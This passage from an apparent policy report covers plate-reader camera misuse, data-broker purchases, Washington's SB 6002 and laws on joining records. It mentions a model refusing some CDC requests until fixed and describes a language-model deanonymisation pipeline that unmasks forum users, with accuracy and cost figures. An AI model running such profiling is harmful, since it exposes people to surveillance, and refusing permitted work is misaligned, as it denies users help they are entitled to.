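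Flock is right that departments choose their settings, and many want to share because the searches are useful. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, reported that police credit the cameras with finding missing people and tracking suspects in violent crimes, including the suspect in a fatal shooting at Brown University. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, said that the technology helps solve more than a million crimes a year and detected over 1,000 missing people and 20,000 stolen cars in July 2026 alone. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway. The Washington researchers cite independent studies that dispute the cameras' effectiveness. Still, a department that searched only its own cameras would lose track of a car thief who crossed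 a state line, which can take as little as an hour.

### The August 2026 controls

In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that at least 50 police officers had faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing Flock and other plate readers, often to follow girlfriends or former wives. About a week later, on 13 August, Flock announced these changes:

- Every police customer must adopt *Audit Assistance*, a tool that flags unusual searches, by the end of the year. About a third had done so voluntarily.
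- Flock will suspend a user whose searches meet its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator reviews them.
- Officers must enter a case code for every search. They can skip this in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review.
- A department can choose the types of offence for which outsiders may search its cameras.
- Flock will keep plate records for seven days by default instead of 30, with a separate "Evidence Mode" for records that an investigation needs longer. Existing customers keep their current limits.

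Audit Assistance looks for search patterns typical of stalking, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches in the middle of the night. It uncovered alleged misuse by three sheriff's deputies in Bibb County, Georgia, according to WGAU's *Flock updates safeguards after reports of improper use of cameras* (2026). In Savannah, the police department fired six employees whom it accused of searching for friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. The department credited Flock's voluntary audit function with the discovery. The Savannah case suggests that an audit can sometimes detect when employees share access with another agency, though the department did not explain what revealed the sharing.

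Nobody outside Flock knows how much misuse the company's audit tool misses. Flock won't disclose the tool's criteria, saying this would help officers avoid detection. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) points out that no independent evaluator has tested the tool, and argues that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, one cannot say whether the audits catch 95% of them or 5%.

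The searches in the Washington study would be harder to catch than a stalker's. The two searches for ICE in Yakima County were too few to count as a burst. The Texas officer's office regarded his work as an investigation, so he could presumably have supplied a case code. The administrator who reviews a flagged search works for the searcher's own department and may approve of the search's purpose. The city whose cameras supplied the data has no part in the review. In some towns the administrator is the police chief, and the Post found that chiefs were among those accused of misuse.

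The offence filter works only if officers report the offence honestly. The ACLU says that when Flock introduced a filter for forbidden search terms in 2025, officers got past it by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe". According to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Flock has since replaced free text with a menu of offence types, which has been compulsory since December 2025. The menu makes the logs tidier, but an officer can pick a false entry as easily as type one. A case code is somewhat better, because an auditor can look up the case and check whether the plate is relevant to it. But the auditor needs access to the searching department's files, which a city in another state doesn't have.

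Shorter retention periods limit how far back a search can go, but they would not have affected the Yakima County searches, which covered little more than the previous 24 hours.

Flock has also hired a security firm, Bishop Fox, to review its products. Such a review is useful for preventing break-ins, but the Border Patrol gained access without breaking in.

### Washington's new law

Washington had no law on plate readers when the study came out. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute Senate Bill 6002* (2026) took effect on 30 March 2026, when the governor signed it. Agencies may now give direct access to their plate-reader systems only to other state and local agencies that the act authorises to collect such data. They may not disclose the data to anyone else unless a judicial proceeding requires it. Washington agencies may therefore no longer give direct access to the Border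 Patrol or to police in Texas.

The law also puts duties on vendors, which departs from Flock's view that sharing is a local decision. A vendor must supply technical controls that prevent unauthorised sharing, including access for federal civil immigration enforcement. Its default settings must not share data with unauthorised organisations, and it may not change the system, even through a software update, without the agency's "knowledge or explicit consent". The back-door access in 2025 may have come through a tick box or a pilot programme, and these rules cover both.

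Agencies must delete plate data after 21 days, with exceptions for evidence, court orders, parking enforcement, traffic studies and commercial vehicle checks. They may not use the cameras for immigration enforcement, or to track people seeking protected healthcare or exercising free speech. They may not collect plate data around clinics, schools, places of worship, courts or food banks. They also need a warrant to obtain privately held plate data, so Yakima's police, whose 2025 sharing report listed 92 Lowe's hardware stores, would now need one for the stores' records.

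Deliberate misuse is a gross misdemeanour, and courts generally cannot admit information obtained by knowingly breaking the rules on use. A vendor that breaks the law commits an unfair trade practice under the state's consumer protection act, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages. Oregon's SB 1516, another 2026 law, also allows suits against vendors.

The side door is now illegal in Washington but still technically possible. Yakima County can keep its access to other Washington agencies' cameras, and one of its officers could run a search and phone ICE with the result. To prove that this had happened, an investigator would need the search log and some evidence of the call.

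### Whether researchers can still get the logs

SB 6002 exempts plate-reader data from Washington's public records act, except for research that doesn't identify anyone. Stanwood paused its cameras in 2025 amid lawsuits over whether the footage was a public record. Drivers have good reason not to want strangers requesting records of their movements. But if the exemption also covered audit logs, nobody could get the logs needed to repeat the University of Washington study.

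The act's exemption from public disclosure does not appear to cover the audit logs. It mentions only plate-reader data, and the act defines "audit trail data", meaning records of who used the system and how, as a separate category that "does not include automated license plate reader data". Another section requires agencies to partly redact unique identifiers in the logs "in any public disclosure", which would make little sense if the logs were secret.

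The act may even make the logs easier to get. Agencies must download them from the vendor and keep them for two years, so a city can no longer say, as Sedro-Woolley did, that it has never run the report. Each entry must include the purpose, offence type, case number and camera locations, and agencies must also record exports and sharing. Each agency must audit its own use once a year and, from December 2027, publish the results and name any other government bodies that had access.

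Researchers will lose some detail. The act doesn't say how much of a plate number an agency must hide, and heavy redaction could conceal that an officer searched for the same car 50 times. A driver who suspects the police are following her may be unable to find her own plate in the log, which weakens her right to sue. An auditor can't rerun an old search to see what it found, because the log is kept for two years but most of the plate data for only 21 days. Agencies may still try other exemptions in the public records act, and the wording leaves them some room to argue that a plate number in a log is plate data.

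### From August to December 2026

Cities have since made different decisions about the cameras. More than 50 agencies or jurisdictions cancelled, suspended or rejected Flock contracts or switched off their cameras between January and mid-August, according to a campaign group's count that Rankin and Lauer cite. Later that month, Guzman's *Washington law enforcement expands Flock camera use amid concerns* (2026) reported that other agencies in Washington state, short of officers, were turning to the cameras to solve crimes faster. Redmond, near Seattle, has removed all 24 of its cameras, according to KIRO 7's *Redmond removes all Flock license plate reader cameras, citing privacy concerns* (2026). Of the ten back-door cities, Renton began taking its cameras down in November and Ellensburg renewed its contract the same month, according to *Renton Is Removing Flock Cameras* (2026) and *Ellensburg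 Renews Its Flock Safety Contract* (2026), both from the campaign site DeFlock The USA.

The dispute has also reached federal court, where people had sued Flock 23 times by late August, according to Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground*. That count excludes suits against cities alone. In October a Georgia man, Tyler Murkerson, sued Flock, Coweta County and its sheriff. He alleges that deputies searched for his car for months while he was suing the sheriff over an earlier arrest. Torpey (2026) reported in *Georgia Man Says Deputies Used Flock Cameras to Track Him* that Murkerson wants to represent everyone whose vehicle Georgia police searched for on Flock without recording an investigative reason. If the court allows that, who can claim would depend partly on whether police left a field in the audit log empty.

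*Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026), published on 3 December, reports a newer lawsuit. It alleges that Flock let federal and out-of-state agencies search data from cameras in California, which bars agencies from sharing plate data across state lines. The court has yet to test these claims, but they resemble the findings in Washington and put Flock's argument about local decisions before a judge. Ownership of the data may also matter in the California case. Flock says its customers own the data, but *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger* (Gioino, 2026) reports that lawyers who reviewed Flock's contracts said the contracts do not define ownership clearly. In Washington, SB 6002 makes the agencies the legal owners.

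A bill introduced in Congress by October would bar federal agencies from using plate readers at all (DeFlock The USA, *Ban Flock Act*, 2026). Under such a ban, federal agencies might still get plate-reader data from police. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that police in more than 2,300 departments assist ICE, and that this help can include sharing Flock data.

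Cities also lose control of plate records by a route that Flock's sharing settings may not cover. *How Cities Are Forced to Funnel License Plate Data* (Koebler, 2026) describes a huge database of plate reads that the federal government built through a programme against drug trafficking. Turning off National Lookup or taking down cameras does not delete the copies a city has already handed over.

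## How bought records and language models produce personal profiles

A police search of Flock's cameras leaves a log entry, but people usually never find out when a government agency buys their personal data from a broker. The records often have no names, but a buyer can identify people by comparing the records with others, and language models can now do much of that work from ordinary text. In 2026 Anthropic tried to contractually prohibit the use of its model for mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by excluding the company from its supply chain.

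### From an app to an agency

In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. A prayer app has a reason to ask for a phone's location, since prayer times and the direction of Mecca depend on it. The user grants access and often learns nothing more about where the data goes, except that a privacy policy may mention sharing it with partners.

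A broker typically combines data from many apps, labels each phone with a number instead of a name, and sells the result. An app maker may not know who buys it. McKenna (2023) explained in *Why US agencies buy personal info* that US law restricts how the government gathers personal information but barely addresses buying it. Congress had passed no general privacy law limiting such sales, and McKenna called purchases of sensitive data a legal grey area.

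An agency generally needs legal process, often a warrant, to get the same records from a phone company. The Supreme Court required a warrant for phone location history in Carpenter (2018) and extended that requirement to short periods in Chatrie (June 2026), but agencies maintain that these rulings cover only records they compel a company to hand over. *How Law Enforcement and Intelligence Agencies Are Buying Your Data from Brokers* (2023), a report in the House of Representatives' records, describes buying records as a way to sidestep the legal requirements.

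The Pentagon admits that it buys commercial data but has not said how much. Just Security lists purchases that lawmakers and the press revealed. The Defense Intelligence Agency receives smartphone location data, including data from devices in the United States. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and includes some people's browsing history and the contents of messages. The ACLU obtained thousands of records showing that civilian agencies within Homeland Security also bought "huge volumes" of phone location data, according to Reason's *Intelligence Services Evade 4th Amendment by Paying for Your Data*.

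Most of the checking happens inside the agencies. An intelligence community policy, last amended in February 2025, sets approval, safeguarding and reporting duties for sensitive commercial data, according to AI Analytics' *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*. But Just Security notes that the 2024 framework did not list even location tracking as sensitive. The framework left each agency to judge whether a dataset held a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifiable information or revealed someone's "pattern of life". Before the framework, advisers to the Director of National Intelligence found that the intelligence community did not know how much commercial data it was collecting, what types, or what it was doing with them. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, obtained their partly declassified report.

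### Why records without names identify people

Records without names can still identify people, though brokers often describe them as anonymous. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) summarises three older results that show this. Latanya Sweeney found that ZIP code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that knowing where a person was at four points in time was enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov used a handful of films to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb.

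Rough arithmetic makes the first result less surprising. Suppose a ZIP code has 10,000 residents, with ages spread evenly over 80 years. There are about 58,000 possible combinations of birth date and gender, or nearly six per resident, so each resident has about an 84% chance of being the only one with their combination.

To name a person who is unique in one dataset, the buyer needs a second dataset that contains the name and some of the same details. A phone that is at one address every night probably belongs to somebody who lives there, and a people-search site will list the residents. This is a joint dependency of the kind in Spera's model, because neither the location records nor the people-search site is enough on its own to identify the phone's owner. In a passage quoted in *ODNI Report on Commercially Available Information*, the intelligence director's advisers wrote that such data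 could "identify every person who attended a protest or rally".

### Linking accounts with language models

The older methods needed structured data, such as ratings or coordinates. Someone who posted on a forum under a false name was fairly safe, because a skilled investigator needed hours to connect the posts to a person. Lermen and colleagues tested whether language models remove that protection. They mostly used accounts whose owners had already linked them to a real identity, so the correct answers were known, and had a model strip out the names, web addresses and other direct identifiers.

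In one experiment, an AI agent with web search tried to identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. It named the right person 226 times and the wrong person 25 times. Its *precision*, the share of its answers that were correct, was therefore 90% (226 of 251). Its *recall*, the share of all targets it correctly identified, was 67% (226 of 338). An attacker can usually raise precision by answering only when confident, but this lowers recall. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

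A larger experiment tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the same people's accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Language models summarised what people had revealed about themselves, a search picked out the most similar accounts, and further models compared the shortlisted accounts and gave a confidence level. For comparison, the researchers adapted the Netflix method to details such as employers, cities and programming languages.

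| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | People found at 99% precision (of 987) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix method | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Search only | 26.3% | 4.4% | 43 |
| Search and comparison, low reasoning effort | 55.0% | 36.0% | 355 |
| Search and comparison, high reasoning effort | 54.2% | 45.1% | 445 |

At 99% precision, the method makes 445 correct matches and four or five wrong ones. It gives no answer for the other 537 or so people.

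The method did much worse when people revealed less. The researchers took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted in both the site's main film forum and a smaller one, and treated each user's two sets of posts as separate accounts. The models could use only the users' opinions of films, and nearly half the users had mentioned just one film in both places. Recall at 99% precision was 2.8%, compared with zero for the Netflix method. At 90% precision, recall ranged from 3.1% for users with one film in common to 48.1% for those with ten or more. In a third test, the researchers split users' Reddit comments into two periods a year apart, and the method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

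These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful person. As the researchers acknowledge, someone who links their forum account to their LinkedIn profile isn't trying to hide, and may have left more clues than someone who is. The researchers also tested the agent on real redacted transcripts from interviews with scientists that Anthropic had conducted and published. The agent appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, although nobody could fully confirm the matches.

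The experiments with LinkedIn also guaranteed that every person had an account to find. Most people have no Hacker News account, and any of them could be wrongly identified as the owner of one. From the Reddit data, Lermen and colleagues estimate that even if only one profile in 10,000 had a match, their method would find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. This estimate holds only if the method made no false matches among the 5,000 profiles they tested that had no match. One false match in 5,000 would mean two in 10,000, against an average of 0.09 correct ones, so precision would drop to about 4%. A match is much more likely to be correct when an investigator already has a short list of suspects.

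Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast software can download user data, detect automated copying and restrict bulk exports. Model providers could watch for attempts to identify people, and could train models to refuse such requests. The researchers are pessimistic about these measures by model providers because their own method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, which are ordinary tasks. Their Hacker News experiment also used models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so no single developer handled every step.

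### What language models add to government data

Long before language models, government analysts combined bought data using tools that mostly looked for a shared identifier, such as a phone number, in two datasets. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), for example, has used a tool from the software company Palantir to link government and commercial records. Language models can also read reports, transcripts and posts that have no identifier in common, according to Just Security. An analyst could ask which people in a dataset are likely to join a protest against ICE, or to organise a rally against abortion. Just Security presents this as a risk, not as something an agency is known to have done. It also warns that the models can be confidently wrong, and that an analyst may fear blame for ignoring a correct warning more than for acting on a false one.

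### Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military use always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

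Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal in February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He pointed out that the government can lawfully buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI could "assemble this scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture" of anyone's life, automatically and on a massive scale. The capability he describes comes from combining the records with a model. The records are lawful to buy and the model is lawful to use, so a contract that allows any lawful use would probably allow the combination as well.

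The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that no further restriction was needed, because law and Pentagon policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. But Just Security reports that the Pentagon does not count large purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. So the two sides could agree that mass surveillance is wrong and still disagree about whether Claude may analyse a data broker's location records.

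The government also objected to a supplier making the decision at all. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belongs to the president and the department, and that the military needs full access to any model in its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, similarly argued that a supplier creates uncertainty for the military when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

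This argument has some force. Voters can remove a president but not a software company's chief executive, and a commander cannot wait for a vendor's permission during an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The worry about delay applies more to weapons than to searches of bought records, which can usually wait a day. If Congress has never decided whether agencies may profile Americans this way, allowing "any lawful use" leaves the decision to the agency that wants to profile them.

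On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Negotiations continued, and on 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

### OpenAI's contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 28 February. The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the original surveillance wording mentioned only "private information", so it did not rule out the use of data from brokers.

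After criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added new language to their agreement on 2 March. The text, published in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), bars the Pentagon from letting the system be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. It states that this prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

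The revision named the data source, so it addressed Amodei's concern about the combination more directly than a general ban on mass surveillance would. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave room for argument. An analyst who searches bought records for a foreign agent's contacts may end up with profiles of many Americans without intending to monitor any of them. TechRadar reported that Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the change but said people's safety should not depend on trusting AI companies or spy agencies. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's muddled messages that week had raised further doubts about its willingness to resist the government.

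In May the Pentagon announced deals for "lawful operational use" with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's refusal had therefore removed one supplier from the pipeline, but other companies' language models could still perform the same function. In Spera's terms, each of these models, combined with the same records, forms another minimal unsafe set.

### What a provider can enforce

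The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic had almost no control over Claude Gov, the version of its model for national security users. Once the model is deployed, Anthropic cannot access it, change it or shut it down, and cannot see what the Pentagon asks it. A monitor scores how risky requests are, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company cannot enforce by technical means. The government's case had assumed that Anthropic could interfere with the model during an operation, and Michael's memorandum warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of fighting.

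A contract still has some value, because a supplier can sue over a breach or refuse to provide the next model. But Anthropic would first have to learn of the breach, and the evidence would be in systems it cannot see, many of them classified.

Training is the one safeguard that stays with a model after delivery, so a refusal works even where the developer has no access. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem. But the Pentagon tests each model before approving it, and could reject one that refuses too much. A model also has to recognise the forbidden task, and a request to summarise where a phone went last month looks the same whether the data was bought from a broker or obtained with a warrant.

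OpenAI says it will enforce its limits by using its own safety systems, running the models only in the cloud, and keeping some of its staff involved. If this works as described, OpenAI has more continuing control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which is odd given the Pentagon's reasons for excluding Anthropic. But OpenAI's staff may see only the text that reaches the model, not where the Pentagon got the data or what it does with the answer.

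### The litigation

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied the company a fair process. It also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk in the first statute, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. By then the government had backed away from its claim of a backdoor and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

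The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other statute on 25 September. Its 2-1 majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that continuing to integrate Claude posed a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had stressed that the model was unpredictable, while Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

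Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). In the meantime, the second designation stands, despite the company's win in California. Neither ruling settles whether an agency may use AI to profile Americans from bought records.

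### Proposals on government purchases

Congress could restrict the data instead of the model. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with bipartisan support, but the Senate never took it up. A similar bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, was still pending in mid-2026, according to Just Security.

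Such a law would apply whichever model an agency used, so an agency could not avoid it by switching suppliers. It would do little about profiles built from public posts like those in Lermen and colleagues' experiments, because agencies generally need no warrant to read what people publish. It would also face opposition from the police. In 2023, concern about police access to brokers' tools was reportedly a major obstacle to a broader federal privacy bill, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

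Disclosure is a more modest proposal that has made some progress. In September 2026 the Director of National Intelligence's office published its first report on commercial data, with statistics on how much sensitive data the intelligence agencies buy, part of what they spend on it and some of its uses. Federal law enforcement agencies publish nothing comparable. In *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?*, Sherman (2026) argues that Congress should require these agencies to disclose what data they buy and how they use it. A list of purchases alone would show which datasets an agency holds, but not which ones its analysts have combined.

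## Laws that govern the joining of records

Some laws require a separate justification for connecting records, even if an agency obtained each record lawfully. A US statute from 1988 imposes this requirement on benefit programmes, and Germany's highest court applied it to police data in 2023. The EU has set rules for linking its border, visa and police databases. US constitutional law has no general rule about joining records, but the Supreme Court has partly accepted a related argument, most recently in June 2026.

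### The US matching act

A welfare office can find claimants with undeclared jobs by comparing its list of recipients with a payroll file. Neither file alone shows the fraud. The comparison also flags honest people, for instance when a clerk has mistyped a Social Security number.

The US *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988* applies when a federal agency discloses its records for comparison in a matching programme. According to the Department of Justice's *Computer Matching Agreements and Notices*, the agency must first have a written agreement with the recipient. The agreement must state the purpose and legal authority, the records involved, the expected savings, and how the agencies will verify results and destroy the data afterwards. It lasts at most 18 months, with a possible one-year extension.

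A *Data Integrity Board* of senior officials in each participating agency, including its inspector general, approves or rejects the agreement. The act also generally requires an agency to verify a match independently before it cuts someone's benefits. According to the Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act of 1974*, the person must get notice and a chance to refute the result.

These checks are sensible but cover only a few kinds of matching. The act applies to comparisons that test eligibility for federal benefits, recover money owed under benefit programmes, or involve federal personnel and payroll records. It excludes some tax matches, security clearance checks, and police work on named suspects. It also excludes research and statistics, although the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Data Integration and Individual Rights* adds that nobody may use data from those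 projects to make adverse decisions about a particular person. The act is part of the US *Privacy Act of 1974*, which defines an "individual" as a citizen or lawful permanent resident, so it gives no rights to a foreign student or an asylum seeker.

An agency also needs no agreement to match only its own records, unless it is looking for grounds to act against federal staff. This exclusion matters more when the government consolidates data. Two agencies need a board's approval to compare their files for benefit fraud, but if one already holds both files, it can usually run the same comparison without approval.

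### Federal data consolidation in 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "eliminating information silos". It directed agencies, as far as the law allowed, to give designated officials full access to unclassified records and to remove barriers to sharing and consolidating data. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act therefore remained in force, but the main lawsuits depended on other laws.

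Unions and a retirees' group sued to stop the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting team, from accessing Social Security records. They relied largely on the Privacy Act's rule that staff may see records only if they need them for their work. A federal judge in Maryland restricted the team's access, but the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions on 6 June 2025 while the case continued.

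Other cases concerned immigration enforcement. In August 2025 a federal judge in California barred the government from using the suing states' Medicaid data to find immigrants, because the agencies had not properly explained why they were abandoning a long-standing policy. In December the judge allowed them to share basic details such as addresses, but not more sensitive records. In November 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C., blocked the tax service from passing taxpayers' addresses to ICE, ruling that this breached tax confidentiality law. In a separate case in February 2026, an appeals court in the same city refused to block the tax service's data-sharing agreement with ICE.

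The matching act generally doesn't cover a search for deportable immigrants, even when the records come from a benefit programme, because the search isn't a check on anyone's benefits. Claimants therefore have more protection when the government suspects them of fraud than when it uses their health records to find where they live.

### The German ruling on police data

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, an analysis platform made by Palantir. The state's police ran it as hessenDATA, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023). The platform automatically copied data from three police databases. It also used phone traffic data, the contents of seized phones and messages between police stations, and officers could ask to add outside sources. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in around 14,000 cases a year.

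Hesse passed a law in 2018 to authorise the platform. The state argued that warnings of serious crimes could go unnoticed when each police database had its own purposes and users. It cited the failure to share information during a series of murders by the NSU, a neo-Nazi group. Hamburg passed a similar law in 2019, but its police had never used it.

The court accepted that joining records can help prevent serious crime, and applied two tests. The first, *purpose limitation*, was already part of German law. Police may generally reuse data as leads for the same task and to protect the same interests. They may reuse it for a new purpose only if the constitution would let them collect it again for that purpose by equally intrusive means. Using data from another authority always counts as a new purpose, so police must label records to show where they came from.

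The second test concerns what the analysis adds. The court pointed out that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the comparing, and could only get through so much. Software removes that limit, and can build profiles of someone's movements, behaviour and relationships that no manual search could produce. In this report's terms, the profile is a composed capability. The court treated automated analysis as a separate intrusion, which needs a stronger justification the more it can reveal. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), its summary of the judgment, sets out these levels:

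| What the law lets the police do | What the law must require |
|---|---|
| Serious intrusion, such as building detailed profiles | An identifiable danger to something especially important, such as life or liberty |
| Less serious intrusion | An identifiable danger to interests of considerable weight, or a weaker sign of danger to especially important ones |
| Learn only what officers could realistically find by hand, more slowly | Purpose limitation may be enough |

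Both laws failed because they belonged in the first row but allowed analysis as a general precaution against crime, even without an identifiable danger. They set almost no limits on data or methods, and did not separate likely offenders from other people in the files. The court judged what the laws permitted, so the governments could not rely on unlimited analysis still being technically impossible.

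The court struck down Hamburg's provision at once. It let Hesse keep using its own until 30 September 2023 at the latest, but only after a particularly serious crime and only if the police expected similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. Officers had to justify each use in writing and could not use data from phone taps, undercover agents or similarly intrusive methods. For the longer term, the court required parliaments themselves to set the basic limits on data and methods. Police authorities may add detailed rules if they publish them and keep records that data protection officers can check.

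The ruling covered the precautionary power, which accounted for about 12,000 of Hesse's 14,000 annual cases, but did not address the power to analyse data to avert a danger. The court also did not decide whether the laws had adequate safeguards for AI, because the complainants had not argued that point well enough. The constitutional test limits the state, so it does not apply directly to private integrators.

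### German legislation since 2023

Hesse has since rewritten its law, and the new version is also under challenge. In a submission to the court, *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, a German hackers' association raised concerns about the law's vague wording, its openness to different methods and the problem of auditing the software (Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx, 2026).

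Other states have adopted such tools. heise online's *Baden-Württemberg decides on the use of Palantir* reported that the state would pay about €25 million under a contract with no exit clause, and that its police were expected to start using the software in the second quarter of 2026. The state keeps the data in German data centres and rules out access from abroad, though Palantir employees regularly work on site and have access to the data centre.

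In 2026 the federal government (Bundesregierung) proposed similar powers for its own police. One bill in the Deutscher Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, covers the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. The government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung der Strafprozessordnung* (2026) would let investigators analyse data across separate criminal proceedings. A third bill deals with terrorism.

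GFF (2026), a German civil liberties group, objected that the drafts contain no rules to protect police data from errors, leaks or manipulation, and would let the police give data to private companies to train AI. Rohrbach (2026) wrote in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters* that officers looking for one small piece of information could end up searching a much larger body of data, and that the bills do nothing to prevent this. In September, Pfeffer (2026) concluded in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that the EU's AI Act will usually class these tools as high-risk, but that many of the constitutional limits remain unsettled. The federal powers were still only planned on 20 October, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026).

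### The EU's linked databases

Two EU regulations of May 2019, numbers 2019/817 and 2019/818, connect databases that the EU built for separate purposes. These cover border crossings, visas, travel authorisations, asylum seekers' fingerprints, foreigners' criminal records, and police alerts. The regulations create four shared tools:

- A search portal queries several databases at once.
- A biometric service compares fingerprints and faces across them.
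- An identity repository stores names, travel documents and biometric data from five of the databases. Police alerts stay outside it.
- An identity detector looks for the same person under different names, and for different people with similar details.

The detector runs automatically whenever an authority adds or changes a record in one of the linked systems. If it finds a possible conflict, it creates a yellow link, and an official must compare the records by hand. The official then turns the link green if the records belong to two different people, white if they belong to one person with a legitimate reason for the difference, or red if identity fraud is suspected. As under the US rule on verification, a person checks the match before an authority acts on it.

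Police who are investigating terrorism or another serious crime can query the repository if they have reasonable grounds to think it will help. The first result shows only which database holds a record, and officers then need access under that database's rules to see the record. But they can infer from a match in the asylum database that the person has probably sought asylum or crossed the border irregularly. National law can also let police use the repository to identify someone they have stopped, such as a person without papers, even if they don't suspect a serious crime.

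The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected in April 2018 to the plan to link the databases. He warned that it would be a "point of no return" and that it blurred the line between managing migration and fighting crime. He also asked for stronger evidence that the police needed the repository for identity checks. The final regulations kept the police identity checks. National data protection authorities and the Supervisor can inspect how officials use the system. But the legislature approved the connections in advance for everyone in the databases, so nobody has to justify each new comparison.

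The rollout is years behind the original target of 2023. The border-crossing database began operating on 12 October 2025, with full operation planned for April 2026. The travel authorisation system was due to follow in the last quarter of 2026, and the identity detector after that. The Supervisor's main concerns are therefore still hard to test in practice.

### The mosaic argument

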